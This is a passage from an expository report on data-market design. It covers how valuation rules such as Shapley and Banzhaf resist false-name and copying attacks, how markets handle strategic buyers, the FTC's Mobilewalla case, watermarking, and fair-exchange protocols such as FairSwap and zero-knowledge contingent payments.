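When A and B hold identical data, each now receives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If A adds a copy under a second name, each of the three names has two identical rivals and receives 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. A's total falls by a third, from 1/4 to 1/6, which makes copying unprofitable. But B's payment falls by two thirds, from 1/4 to 1/12, even though B did nothing wrong, so A might still copy if it wanted to drive B out of the market.

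The choice of λ = ln 2 comes from the worst case for the market, in which so many sellers hold the same data that one more copy hardly changes the Shapley value of each name. A seller with c extra copies could then earn almost c + 1 times as much, so the discount must shrink each payment by at least a factor of c + 1. With λ = ln 2, each copy halves the payment, which shrinks it by a factor of 2^c. This equals c + 1 for one copy and exceeds it for any larger number. A smaller λ would leave a single copy profitable.

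The rule reduces sellers' pay even when nobody cheats. In the two-seller example, the sellers receive only half the money even before A makes any copy. If ten honest pharmacies had files that were each 50% similar to the other nine, the discount would be 2 to the power −4.5, and together they would receive only about 4% of the revenue. If the broker keeps the rest, it profits from every similarity it reports, and sellers may be unable to check the figures.

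A can also disguise the copy. Suppose A alters it until its measured similarity to the originals falls to one half, without making it less useful. The copy then earns 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.17 and A's original earns 0.12, for a total of 0.28, which is more than the 0.25 A would have earned honestly.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when sellers are anonymous. If A and B hold the same data and A sells it under two names, the market operator sees three identical files, just as it would with three separate sellers, so it has to pay the same amounts. A rule that pays out all the money and treats identical files equally must give each name 1/3. That is right for three separate sellers, but it gives A 2/3 for copying. To stop copying, the market has to hold back some of the money or find out who the sellers are.

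### The Banzhaf value

Another approach keeps the idea of added value but changes how the average is taken. For the Banzhaf value, toss a coin for each of the other sellers to decide whether it takes part, and average what seller i adds to the resulting group:

β(i) = [ 1 / 2^(n−1) ] × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives most weight to middle-sized groups. When data has diminishing returns, it adds the most value to small groups, so a copier gains when weight shifts towards small groups.

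Han and colleagues illustrate this with three sellers. One of them adds a value of 3 on its own, an average of 2 when it joins one other seller, and 1 when it joins both. The Shapley value weights these amounts equally and pays the seller 2. If the seller makes one copy, the weights for its combined income become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its total rises to 2.33. Under the Banzhaf value, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 with or without the copy, so the total stays at 2. A second copy would reduce the total to 1.5, and a third copy would reduce it to 1.

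More generally, Han and colleagues prove that a rule of this type resists copying exactly when copying never raises the running total of the weights, added from the smallest group size to the largest, at any point. The Banzhaf value meets this condition, but the Shapley value does not. In experiments with forest-cover records and two collections of images, the copier's share grew with each copy under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf value.

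The Banzhaf value has two drawbacks for a market. First, a seller who copies data still reduces the income of another seller who holds the same data. When A and B hold identical data, each receives 1/2. If A then sells a copy under a second name, each of the three names receives 1/4, so A still receives 1/2 in total but B's income falls by half.

The other is that the payments need not match the revenue. Suppose one pharmacy's file is worth $3,600, any two are worth $7,200, and a third adds nothing. The Banzhaf value awards each pharmacy $2,700, for a total of $8,100, which is $900 more than the buyer paid. Scaling the payments to match the revenue can bring the original problem back. In the example with identical data, scaling three payments of 1/4 up to a total of 1 gives each name 1/3, so the copier, with two names, gets 2/3.

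Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small groups and never pays out more than the revenue. But it is harsher on B. If A makes one copy, A's income falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and B's falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

### Paying for variety

A market can also measure the data itself, without training any models. Volume-based valuation treats each row as a point in space and values the dataset by how widely the points spread. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a set of tools for comparing valuation methods, gives the volume of a dataset as the square root of the determinant of XᵀX, where X is the data table with one row per record. A varied dataset has a larger volume than a narrow cluster of points.

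This formula alone does not resist copying. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a volume of 1, and adding a copy of each row doubles the volume to 2. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) describes a modified version, robust volume, that is meant to withstand copying and needs no test data from the buyer.

The bigger weakness is that volume ignores labels, the answers a model is supposed to learn. According to *OpenDataVal*, earlier research found that this is often the main reason the method does poorly in practical tasks. A pharmacy could attach the wrong diagnosis to every patient without changing the volume. It could even raise the volume by inventing unusual patients, so this method should follow the checks for fabrication described earlier and cannot replace them.

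*LAVA* (2023) measures the distance between a seller's data and a sample of the data the buyer wants, taking labels into account. The distance depends only on the proportions of different kinds of record, so repeating a whole dataset five times leaves it unchanged. Repeating one especially valuable record many times distorts the proportions and makes the score worse. But this protects only against copies within one account. If the market scores each account separately, A's original and its copy under another name get the same good score, and A is paid for both.

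### Paying groups of matching data

The remedies so far adjust what each name earns. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, argue against paying by name, because sellers can create as many names as they like. They prove that no rule can pay every submitted name its exact Shapley value and also stop sellers from gaining through false names. Their proof is the splitting example, where the Shapley value requires paying A 1/2 before the split and each name 1/3 afterwards, so A gains by splitting.

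The theorem is narrower than it may sound, since requiring exact Shapley values leaves no payments to choose. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues rules out more, because it covers every rule that pays out all the money and treats identical files equally. What Burnat and Davidson add is a different unit of payment. Their method has five steps:

1. Compare the submitted records and link any two that appear to be the same, using evidence such as file fingerprints, similarity scores or licence details.
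2. Put all records that are connected by links, directly or through other records, into one group.
3. Replace the copies in each group with a single representative, so that ten copies of a record don't count ten times in training.
4. Calculate the Shapley or Banzhaf value of each group, as if the groups were the sellers.
5. Divide each group's payment among the names that contributed to it.

This handles copying when A's data differs from B's. A's original and all its copies form one group and B's file forms another, so the number of groups stays the same however many copies A makes.

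The hard case is when A and B hold the same data. All three files then fall into one group worth 1, and the market must still decide how to divide the money. If it divides the money equally among names, A gets 2/3, as before. If it divides by owner, each pharmacy gets 1/2, but the market must know that A owns two of the names.

Burnat and Davidson therefore need two conditions to guarantee that a seller gains nothing from using false names. The attack must leave the groups and their representatives unchanged, and the seller's names must together receive the same share of each group's earnings as its single honest name would have. If both hold, every group earns what it did before and the seller gets the same fraction, so its income can't change. When the conditions hold only roughly, Burnat and Davidson show that the possible gain depends on how much value moves into new groups, how far the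 values of existing groups shift, how much extra share the false names get within groups, and how accurately the market estimates the values.

### How well grouping works

Burnat and Davidson tested the method in a simulated market with eight sellers, each holding 60 examples for training a classifier. They measured the attacker's total income as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly, so a score of 1 means cheating didn't change its income. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

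| Attack | Even split among names | Shapley value | Banzhaf value, not scaled | Groups by similarity | Groups by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies under false names | 2.39 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies under false names | 2.39 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Clean split into three names | 2.40 | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Under the ordinary Shapley value, a copier earned 74% more than an honest seller. Grouping by similarity removed the whole gain and left the copier slightly worse off, but it had no effect on clean splits, in which each false name holds different records. Only grouping by true owner stopped those. In that test, the researchers told the program who owned each record, which the operator of a real market would have to find out.

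Results also depend heavily on how similar two records must be before the market links them. A threshold that is too high misses altered copies, while one that is too low groups honest sellers together. With photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped the copier. With news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 the copier earned about 1.8 times what it would have earned honestly.

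Wrongly merging honest sellers can be worse than having no defence. In one test, Burnat and Davidson deliberately linked 40% of the pairs that belonged to different sellers and divided each group's money equally among the names in it. The attacker's income rose to 2.46 times the honest level, compared with 1.71 under the plain Shapley value, because the attacker's false names received several shares of the money in other sellers' groups. Missing 40% of the true links did much less harm, raising the attacker's income to 1.13 times the honest level. When 20% of unrelated pairs were wrongly linked, dividing the money according to the number of distinct records each name supplied cut the attacker's income from 1.80 to 1.38 times the honest level.

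A market can look for a safe threshold before it opens. Burnat and Davidson measured how similar unrelated records usually are to each other, and altered copies to their originals, in a new collection of photographs. They predicted that any threshold from 0.78 up would work. When they ran the attack, the copier gained nothing at 0.80 or above but still earned 1.7 times its honest income at 0.75. The result is encouraging, but the prediction assumed a particular way of altering copies, and a seller could choose another.

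The tests were also small. A single trial with eight sellers, each with 100 news articles, took more than two hours. If most records in a market are unique, there are almost as many groups as records, and the calculation may become impractical.

### Why clean splits leave no trace

If pharmacy A sells January to June under one name and July to December under another, no record appears twice, and the two files look just like those of two smaller pharmacies. No similarity threshold can link them without also linking separate pharmacies. In the benchmark, a loose threshold of 0.85 raised the income of the seller that split its data from 1.60 to 1.84 times the honest level.

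The evidence has to come from outside the data. Pharmacies need licences, so a broker can ask for a licence number and pay only one account for each. For other sellers, it could check company registrations, bank accounts or patterns of account use. These checks cost money and privacy, and a seller can still recruit a friend to open an account. (Separate sellers can also coordinate without any false names, which the section on collusion takes up.)

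A fee for each account is a cruder option. Suppose A and B are both indispensable and share $7,200 equally. A gains $1,200 by splitting its data under a second name, another $600 by adding a third and another $360 by adding a fourth. With a fee of $500 per extra account, A would stop at three names. A fee of $1,200 would deter splitting altogether, but if it applied to every account, an honest seller would pay a third of its $3,600.

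Some payment rules make splitting pointless, even without identity checks. Burnat and Davidson also tested equal pay for every row, and a clean split earned exactly the honest amount, because dividing a file doesn't change the number of rows. Copying earned 1.77 times as much, but a market could remove duplicates before paying. The drawback is that useless rows earn as much as useful ones. That may be acceptable when sellers supply similar data of known quality, as three audited pharmacies might.

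### Lying while the market measures value

In the attacks described so far, sellers change what they submit or the names they use. Sellers who keep their records and send only model updates can also cheat while the market is valuing their data. To calculate Shapley values, the broker asks the sellers to retrain the model with different parts of the data left out, but it cannot see which records each seller uses. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a seller can exploit this.

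Suppose A has two blocks of data and B has one, each block adds $2,400 to the model's value, and the broker calculates a Shapley value for each block. An honest A receives $4,800 and B receives $2,400. The broker has already trained the full model, so A can't change its value of $7,200, but it can distort the smaller trial runs in two ways:

- When the broker asks for one of A's blocks alone, A secretly uses both, so the block appears to be worth $4,800.
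- When the broker asks for one of A's blocks together with B's, A feeds in bad data, so the combination appears to be worth nothing.

B's block still appears to add $2,400 when it comes first or last, but it appears to subtract $4,800 when it comes between A's two blocks. The three positions are equally likely, so B's average is zero and A receives the full $7,200. The buyer has no reason to complain, since the model it bought is as good as before.

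In experiments with three sellers, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 106% to 210%, depending on how the data was divided among the sellers. Paying each seller what the buyer would lose without that seller's data was far more vulnerable to the attack, and in one setting the attacker's score rose more than 500-fold. The attack can also hurt buyers who use these scores to choose data for their next model. In one test, the accuracy of a model trained on the two top-ranked blocks of data fell from 89.9% to 83.5%.

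Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called Truth-Shapley, which sets each seller's total payment using only trials in which every seller contributes either all of its data or none. A's total is the average of what its whole file is worth alone and what it adds to B's. A can't spoil the trial of B's data alone, because it takes no part in that trial, and in the other trials it wants the model to do as well as possible. A again receives $4,800, which a second calculation divides between A's blocks. In the experiments, the attack gained nothing under this rule.

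The proof assumes that sellers believe their real data is the best they could use in the trials. A seller who obtained the buyer's test questions could do better by training on the answers. The rule also works only if each seller has one name. If A registers its two blocks as separate sellers, the broker will again run trials with one block and not the other, and A can use the same lies to collect the full $7,200. The broker could prevent the lies by having sellers upload their data and running the trials itself, but many sellers choose model updates because they don't want to hand over their records.

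### Choosing a rule

When sellers' identities are easy to verify, as with licensed pharmacies, the simplest choice is to allow one account per owner, remove duplicates and pay the ordinary Shapley value. An anonymous market has to accept overpaying some cheats or underpaying some honest sellers. Grouping by similarity is probably the best starting point there, provided that the operator tests the threshold on its own data and can tolerate clean splits.

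| Rule | Attack it stops | Cost to honest sellers | Evidence of identity it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for each name | None of those described here | None if everyone is honest; otherwise cheats take part of their share | Proof that every name is a separate seller |
| Similarity discount | Exact copies, but not well-disguised ones | Lower pay for any resemblance; one rival's copy can cut income by two thirds | None |
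| Banzhaf value, not scaled | Copies; splits in the cases tested | One rival's copy can halve income; payments may not match revenue | None |
| Robust volume | Copies | Accurate labels earn nothing extra | None for copies |
| Creators placed before packagers | Repackaging of other people's data | An independent seller of the same data may lose its pay if the record treats it as a copier | A trusted record of who came first |
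| Groups by similarity | Exact and altered copies | Wrongly merged sellers lose income | Ownership evidence when separate sellers hold matching data |
| Groups by verified owner | Copies and clean splits | Identity checks cost money and privacy | Licences, company records or bank accounts |
| Equal pay per distinct row | Exact copies and clean splits | Good data earns no more than poor data | None |
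| Truth-Shapley | Lies during valuation trials | None found in the experiments | One verified name per seller |

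## Stopping buyers from underpaying or taking data without paying

Dividing the money fairly does little for sellers if the buyer has paid too little in the first place. A drug maker can bid low now to make the data cheaper later, understate how useful the data was, or copy what it sees while deciding whether to buy. (Refusing to pay after delivery is a problem for escrow, which the next section covers.)

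### Bidding low to bring down later prices

A second-price auction works for a single exclusive licence. But when the broker can sell any number of copies, there may be no losing bid to set the price, so the broker may have to learn the price from earlier bids.

Suppose the broker also sells a monthly summary of the pharmacies' records to any firm that wants it. Most firms would pay up to $1,000, and drug maker X would pay up to $1,500. The broker sets a price before each firm's sealed bid arrives. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the firm gets the summary and pays that price, not its bid. A firm that bids only once therefore can't gain by bidding low.

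But X can lower the price by bidding low and coming back later. Under the crudest pricing rule, the next price equals the last bid. If the price is $1,000 and X bids $300, the broker turns X away and lowers the price to $300. X can then return, perhaps under another name, and buy the summary at that price.

Raul Castro Fernandez proposed three defences in *Protecting Data Markets from Strategic Buyers* (2022). Zhang and colleagues, including Castro Fernandez, describe how the defences work. The simplest is to set the price from a group of bids instead of the latest one. Suppose the broker collects ten bids and picks the price that would have earned the most from them. If nine firms bid $1,000 and X bids $300, a price of $1,000 would have earned $9,000 and a price of $300 would have earned $3,000, so the price stays at $1,000. X would have to place eight of the ten bids to bring it down to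 $300.

A smaller underbid can still lower the price. If X bids $910, a price of $910 would have sold to all ten firms and earned $9,100, so the broker cuts the price by $90. In this example, k low bids in a group of n can reduce the price by almost k/n. Larger groups give more protection but make the price slower to follow real changes in demand. Zhang and colleagues note that there is no theoretical guarantee of how strongly grouping discourages low bids, or of which group size works best.

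X could also keep bidding low every month. To prevent this, Castro Fernandez makes low bidders wait before they can bid again, which hurts them because data is often useful only until a deadline. X makes a profit of $500 if it pays $1,000 today, or $1,200 if it holds out and gets the summary for $300. Holding out is worthwhile only if the price has more than a 42% chance of falling to $300 before X's deadline, and a long enough wait makes that unlikely.

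A firm that really values the summary at $300 loses nothing by waiting, as long as the price stays above that. The algorithm sets the waiting period by predicting when the firm's bid will become competitive, so a bad prediction could make an honest firm miss a price it could afford. Buyers can also get around the rule by bidding low from one account and buying from another, so a market that relies on waiting periods needs the same identity checks for buyers as for sellers.

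The remaining defence is to add random noise to the price, so that buyers cannot predict it. If X knows that the price is $1,000, it can bid that amount and hide that it would pay $1,500. If the price is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between $800 and $1,200, a bid of $1,000 fails half the time, so X has a reason to bid more. But bids from firms that would pay only $1,000 also fail half the time, so the broker loses sales.

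Castro Fernandez tested the techniques in a user study and simulations, and reports that participants bid strategically and that the techniques are effective.

### When a market can safely learn from bids

A pricing rule can meet its revenue target even when buyers underbid. The market designed by Agarwal and colleagues assigns a weight to each candidate price. After every bid, the operator raises the weights of the prices that would have earned the most, then draws the next price at random, with higher-weighted prices more likely to be chosen. Castro Fernandez's algorithm uses the same basic method. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, over many buyers, average revenue approaches what the best single price would have earned from the same bids. But if every firm bids $300, the best single price is $300, so the rule meets its target while sellers lose $700 to underbidding on each sale.

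Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each buyer comes only once. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) drops that assumption and finds that a seller can't benefit from basing prices on a buyer's past behaviour if the buyer plans ahead. The paper cites evidence that buyers in real search-advertising auctions behave strategically, which lowers the seller's revenue.

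Huang, Liu and Wang (2018) reach a more hopeful result in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*. They show that a seller can learn a good price from strategic bidders if no bidder joins more than a tiny share of the auctions, or if bidders value future gains somewhat less than present ones. Their method controls what each bidder learns using techniques from differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect a result.

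This suggests that, of Castro Fernandez's defences, grouping is most likely to work when a buyer is one of many bidders, and waiting periods when a buyer is in a hurry. A broker with two patient customers can't rely on either defence, and would probably do better to set a fixed price and not change it.

### Charging for measured accuracy

Buyers often know what a better prediction is worth to them, even when they don't know what a dataset is worth. The logistics company in Agarwal and colleagues' market, for example, might lose $10,000 a week when its capacity is 10% too high or too low, so it might offer $1,000 for each percentage point by which the market improves its forecasts. The market's operator charges for the improvement and gives the company only the trained model's predictions, so the company never sees the data and can't copy it.

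The operator sets a price per point before the bid arrives. A buyer who bids at least that much gets predictions based on the full data. For a lower bid, the operator deliberately degrades the data, for example by adding random noise to the numbers. The buyer then pays

b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz,

where b is the bid and G(b) is the gain in accuracy that it obtains. The formula comes from the economist Roger Myerson.

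Suppose the price is $1,000 per point and the full data would improve X's forecasts by 10 points. Bids below the price reduce the gain in proportion, so a bid of $600 brings 6 points. Each point is actually worth $800 to X.

| X's bid per point | Gain in accuracy | Worth to X | Payment | X's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 6 points | $4,800 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| $800 | 8 points | $6,400 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
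| $1,000 | 10 points | $8,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

X does best by bidding its true value, because the formula charges for each small improvement at the lowest bid that would have obtained it. Raising the bid from $600 to $800 brings two more points at an average of $700 each, less than they are worth to X, while raising it again to $1,000 brings another two at an average of $900 each, more than they are worth. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the market can make honest bidding the best plan if and only if a higher bid never makes the predictions worse.

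Their proof also assumes that buyers don't alter the prediction task, but buyers supply the answers used to measure accuracy. Suppose X wants to predict which patients will refill their prescriptions. Half of them do, so guessing is right 50% of the time, while a model trained on the pharmacies' data is right 80% of the time, a gain of 30 points. X leaves the training answers alone but secretly reverses a random quarter of the test answers. The model now scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%, so the gain appears to be 15 points and X's bill is half what it should be. X's predictions about future patients are still just as accurate.

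Agarwal and colleagues mention that the market could measure accuracy on future demand instead of a test set. X could not prepare those answers in advance, but it could still lie about what happened. The pharmacies know which patients came back, but they gain from a high score. An insurer's claims records would be a better test, because neither X nor the pharmacies control them.

Some buyers don't want to hand over their code or their prediction task. *Data Market Platforms* (2020) describes an arrangement in which such a buyer receives the data, runs its code on its own computers and then tells the market what the data was worth. The buyer has a reason to report a low value, so the deposit formula from the section on checking data applies here too. If the market can verify one report in five, the deposit must be more than four times the amount the buyer would save by lying. But verification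 would probably mean rerunning the buyer's code, which the buyer didn't want to share. Zhang and colleagues say that extending Castro Fernandez's defences to payments made after use needs more study.

### How Mobilewalla kept data from auctions it lost

Most online adverts are sold through an automated auction that takes a fraction of a second. While a page or app loads, an advertising exchange sends details about the person viewing it to potentially dozens of bidders. The winner pays to show an advert, but the losers receive the same details without paying. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited an estimate that these systems broadcast the average American internet user's activity 747 times a day.

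Mobilewalla, a data broker in Georgia, bid in these auctions on behalf of advertisers. The FTC (2024) says the bid requests included a device's advertising identifier, the time and, if the user had turned on location sharing, a precise location. According to the FTC's complaint, Mobilewalla kept this information even when it lost the auction. Between January 2018 and June 2020, it collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations, from exchanges and other sources. MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* reports that 60% of the company's location data in that period came from bidding exchanges. That share includes data from both the auctions it won and those it lost.

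The exchanges' rules prohibited using the data for anything except advertising. But the FTC notes in a blog post on the case that few if any technical controls stop a losing bidder from keeping the data it receives. Mobilewalla sold raw location data to advertisers, analytics firms and other brokers. The complaint also alleges that it drew a virtual boundary around certain healthcare centres and the homes of a set of employees, so that a client could poach nurses for a competitor. In June 2020 Mobilewalla produced a report on people who had protested against the killing of George Floyd, including their racial backgrounds.

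Mobilewalla settled, and the FTC finalised its order on 13 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission issued finalised order against Mobilewalla*. The commissioners approved it four to one. The order bans the company from selling sensitive location data and from collecting data from advertising auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them. The FTC says it had never before alleged that collecting auction data for other purposes was unfair. Mobilewalla must also delete its old location data, with some exceptions, and tell its customers to do the same. The proposed terms, which run for 20 years, included no fine for past conduct, though each future violation could cost up to $51,744.

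The order binds only Mobilewalla. Other losing bidders still receive the data, and only the exchanges' rules and the risk of a similar case restrain them. The exchanges could send less detail, such as a city instead of exact coordinates. But advertisers have pushed for more detail because they will pay more for an advert if they know who will see it.

### Previews, free samples and test runs

A request for bids shows buyers what is for sale, and some of them can use what they have seen without buying anything. Any seller who offers free samples of data runs the same risk.

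The first few records are often the most valuable. In the earlier example about average doses, individual doses varied with a standard deviation of 10 milligrams, so an average of 100 measurements has a typical error of 1 milligram, and an average of 25 has a typical error of 2. A pharmacy that gives away 25 of its 100 measurements therefore gives away half the precision, and a drug maker that can accept an error of 2 milligrams doesn't need to buy the rest. If four pharmacies each offer 25 free measurements of the same kind, the drug maker can collect 100 without paying anyone.

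Sellers may offer samples anyway, to show that their data is good. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) models a market in which sellers can give away a few measurements before the buyer runs an auction to buy more. The buyer judges each seller's data quality by how much the free measurements vary.

A buyer with several accounts could also collect a different sample with each one. The broker can prevent this by drawing one random sample from the finished file and showing the same records to everyone.

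Test runs reveal less data than samples. *Try Before You Buy* (2020) describes a marketplace where the buyer submits its algorithm to a closed environment, or sandbox, and learns how accurate it would be if trained on each dataset. The buyer can't see or copy the records. But if X supplies both the algorithm and the test, it can use the score to extract information about the records. X could write an algorithm that gets exactly 37.42% of the answers right when the first record shows a certain drug and dose, and a different percentage for every other combination. A score with two decimal places has about 10,000 possible values, which is enough to describe most of a record. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage reduces this to about 100 values. The marketplace should also limit the number of test runs, since X could otherwise extract the file piece by piece.

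### What watermarks and fines can prove about resale

Once X has bought a file, it can sell copies to others. A watermark makes these copies easier to trace by giving each buyer a slightly different version. For example, the broker might secretly pick 40 of the 30,000 records in the pharmacies' combined file. For each buyer, it tosses a coin for each of these records and moves the dispensing date forward by a day if the coin lands heads. This changes about 20 dates in each buyer's copy, which hardly affects most analyses.

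Suppose a copy turns up at drug maker Y, and all 40 dates match X's version. A copy from any other source would match by chance only about once in a trillion times. If X deleted half the records before selling the file, about 20 of the marks would survive, and the chance of a coincidental match would still be only about one in a million. X could destroy the marks by changing dates at random throughout the file, but that would make the data less useful. Two buyers who collude by comparing their versions can find about half of the marks. Using more marks can partly offset this.

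A match proves that the copy came from X's version of the file, but not that X sold it. A hacker or a disloyal employee might have taken it, or the broker might have leaked it, since the broker made X's version and knows where the marks are. An independent party could add the marks and deliver the file directly to X, so that the broker never holds X's version. Watermarks also don't help if X sells only what it learned from the data, such as a table of average doses by district, which would look almost the same whichever version X had used.

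A contract can forbid resale and set a fine for it, but the pharmacies still need evidence that X broke the contract, and the fine has to make up for the cases they never discover. If X can sell a copy to Y for $4,000 and the pharmacies have a 20% chance of proving it, the fine must exceed $20,000. But American courts may refuse to enforce a fine far above the seller's likely loss. If that loss is the $8,000 that Y might have paid them, and the fine is the same, resale remains profitable unless the chance of proof is more than 50%. The contract also binds only X, so Y breaks no promise to the pharmacies by passing the file on to someone else.

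Advertising exchanges could use a similar method to catch bidders who keep data from auctions they lost. An exchange could send each bidder a few fake advertising identifiers that no other bidder receives. If one of these identifiers later appeared in a data broker's files, the exchange would know which bidder it came from. The method would not catch a bidder who kept the data for its own use.

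## Exchanging data for money through escrow and blockchain registries

After winning the auction, drug maker X still has to swap $8,000 for the pharmacies' file. If the pharmacies send the file first, X can keep it and refuse to pay. If X pays first, the pharmacies can keep the money and send nothing, or send 30,000 rows of nonsense. A fair exchange is a trade in which either both sides get what they agreed to or neither does.

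### Why two strangers need a third party

Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner showed in 1999 that two parties who don't trust each other cannot guarantee a fair exchange by sending messages only to each other. At the start neither side has what it wants, and at the end of a successful exchange both do, so some message must be the first to give one side everything it wanted. The side that receives this message can then stop while the other is still waiting. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) later proved the related result that the problem has no solution without some participant that everybody trusts in advance.

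Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that a seller has no effective way to ensure that a buyer who returns data hasn't kept a copy. A seller waiting for payment also can't tell whether the buyer is cheating or the connection is slow.

Trading in instalments limits how much either side can steal. If the pharmacies send the file in 100 parts and X pays $80 for each, neither side can take more than one part or one payment. But this works only if every part is worth about the same. If X needs only a rough average, it can stop after 25 parts, having paid $2,000 for most of what it wanted. The pharmacies can also cheat if the file is useless until complete, by stopping after 99 parts, when X has paid $7,920 and has nothing it can use.

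The usual solution is an escrow agent, who collects the file and the money, checks them, and then gives the file to the buyer and the money to the seller. But an agent who can check the file can also read it, copy it and sell it to drug maker Y. The agent could also take a bribe to approve a bad file, or disappear with the $8,000. *Public Channel-Based Fair Exchange Protocols with Advertising* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, 2025) notes that even an honest agent may be hacked. The most secure agents are also likely to be expensive.

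Giving the agent less to hold reduces the risk. The pharmacies could send X the encrypted file and leave only the decryption key with the agent, who would release it once X had paid. The agent would then have nothing to read, but it couldn't check in advance that the key opened the right file. It could still work out afterwards who had cheated. Most blockchain protocols follow this plan, with a program in place of the agent.

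### Hashes, blockchains and smart contracts

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. Changing one dose in the pharmacies' file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If X knows the fingerprint of the file it agreed to buy, it can confirm that it received exactly that file.

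Hashes can also show that a single record belongs to a file. To build a structure called a Merkle tree, a computer hashes each of the 30,000 records, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one fingerprint remains. Anyone who has that fingerprint can check a record using 15 other hashes, about 480 bytes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes.

A blockchain is a log that many computers copy. They add entries in blocks, and each block includes the hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would break every later link. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it by fixed rules. On Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for smart contracts, users pay for each step in units called gas. Storage on the blockchain is expensive, so the data file has to stay elsewhere. Anybody can read a contract's contents, so it can't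 be used to store secrets.

### FairSwap: pay first, complain if the data is wrong

Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust (2018), in *FairSwap*, use a smart contract as a judge that works only when the two sides disagree. Suppose that X and the pharmacies have agreed on the fingerprint of the file. The sale then runs as follows:

1. The pharmacies cut the file into pieces and encrypt them, along with every intermediate hash in the calculation that leads from the pieces to the agreed fingerprint. They send this bundle to X.
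2. They give the contract a fingerprint of the encrypted bundle and a commitment to the key, a cryptographic sealed envelope that stops them from changing it later.
3. X checks that the bundle matches its fingerprint and locks $8,000 in the contract.
4. The pharmacies reveal the key. If they miss the deadline, X gets its money back.
5. X decrypts the bundle and has a fixed time to complain. If it doesn't, the contract pays the pharmacies.

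X can prove a complaint without showing the contract the whole file. If the pharmacies sent the wrong data, the hashes in the bundle can't all be right, so at some step two of them don't combine to give the next one. X submits those three encrypted values and the short chains of hashes that tie them to the bundle, about two kilobytes in total. The contract decrypts the three values, repeats that step, finds the error and refunds X. An honest seller is safe from false complaints, because X can't produce a false value that matches the bundle's fingerprint.

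The method works for any condition that a computer can check in small steps, such as whether every date falls in March. But the bundle grows with the number of steps, so Banerjee and Ruj consider the method inefficient for complicated conditions. A buyer who misses the complaint period also has to pay for whatever arrived. *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) reduces the contract's work when both sides are honest. If they disagree, the buyer and seller take turns narrowing down the dispute.

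Revealing the key on a public blockchain also lets Y read the file without paying if Y has intercepted the encrypted copy. *Privacy-preserving FairSwap* (Avizheh, Haffey and Safavi-Naini, 2022) shows that leaks to outsiders can undermine the fairness of the exchange as well as its privacy. The seller should therefore use a new key for every sale. Della Monica and colleagues go further and encrypt the key itself so that only the buyer can read it. A buyer who complains gives the contract the secret needed to check the key.

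The deeper limitation is that the buyer needs a trustworthy source for the fingerprint. In *Practical Exchange for Unique Digital Goods*, Ersoy, Genç and colleagues object that these protocols generally assume a publicly known fingerprint, which doesn't help a buyer who must take the seller's word for what it describes. If the pharmacies invent 30,000 prescriptions and supply the fingerprint of the invented file, FairSwap will deliver exactly that file.

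### Proving the data is right before payment

Zero-knowledge contingent payments remove the need for complaints. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The pharmacies send X the encrypted file, a commitment to the key, and a proof that the committed key decrypts the file to data that meets the agreed condition. After checking the proof, X locks its money in a contract that pays the pharmacies when they reveal the key.

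In 2016 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell bought the solution to a sudoku this way for 0.1 bitcoin. The following year Matteo Campanelli and three colleagues found that a buyer could cheat. The proof system needs a set of starting parameters, which a neutral party should generate. In the sudoku program the buyer generated them, so that the seller couldn't fake a proof. A dishonest buyer could choose parameters that made the seller's proof reveal the contents of one square, and so learn it without paying. Campanelli's team wrote a program that did this.

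The seller can fix this by testing the parameters before using them and refusing any that could leak information. Georg Fuchsbauer showed in 2019 that some of the proposed fixes were insufficient, so it took another attempt to get this right. Without an adequate test, a buyer could learn one value from each abandoned purchase and come back for more, much as a buyer could extract records from repeated test runs.

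*Fair Data Exchange* (Ertem Nusret Tas and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to large files. It uses a special fingerprint of the file that lets the seller prove things about the file. As Khabbazian describes it in *Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency* (2025), the seller first posts its price and a public code that matches its secret key. It then sends the buyer the encrypted file and a proof that the secret key will decrypt it to the file with the right fingerprint. The buyer checks the proof and locks the payment, which the seller can claim only by revealing a key that matches the code. If the seller doesn't claim the payment by a deadline, the buyer gets a refund. The sale takes three blockchain transactions and has no complaint period.

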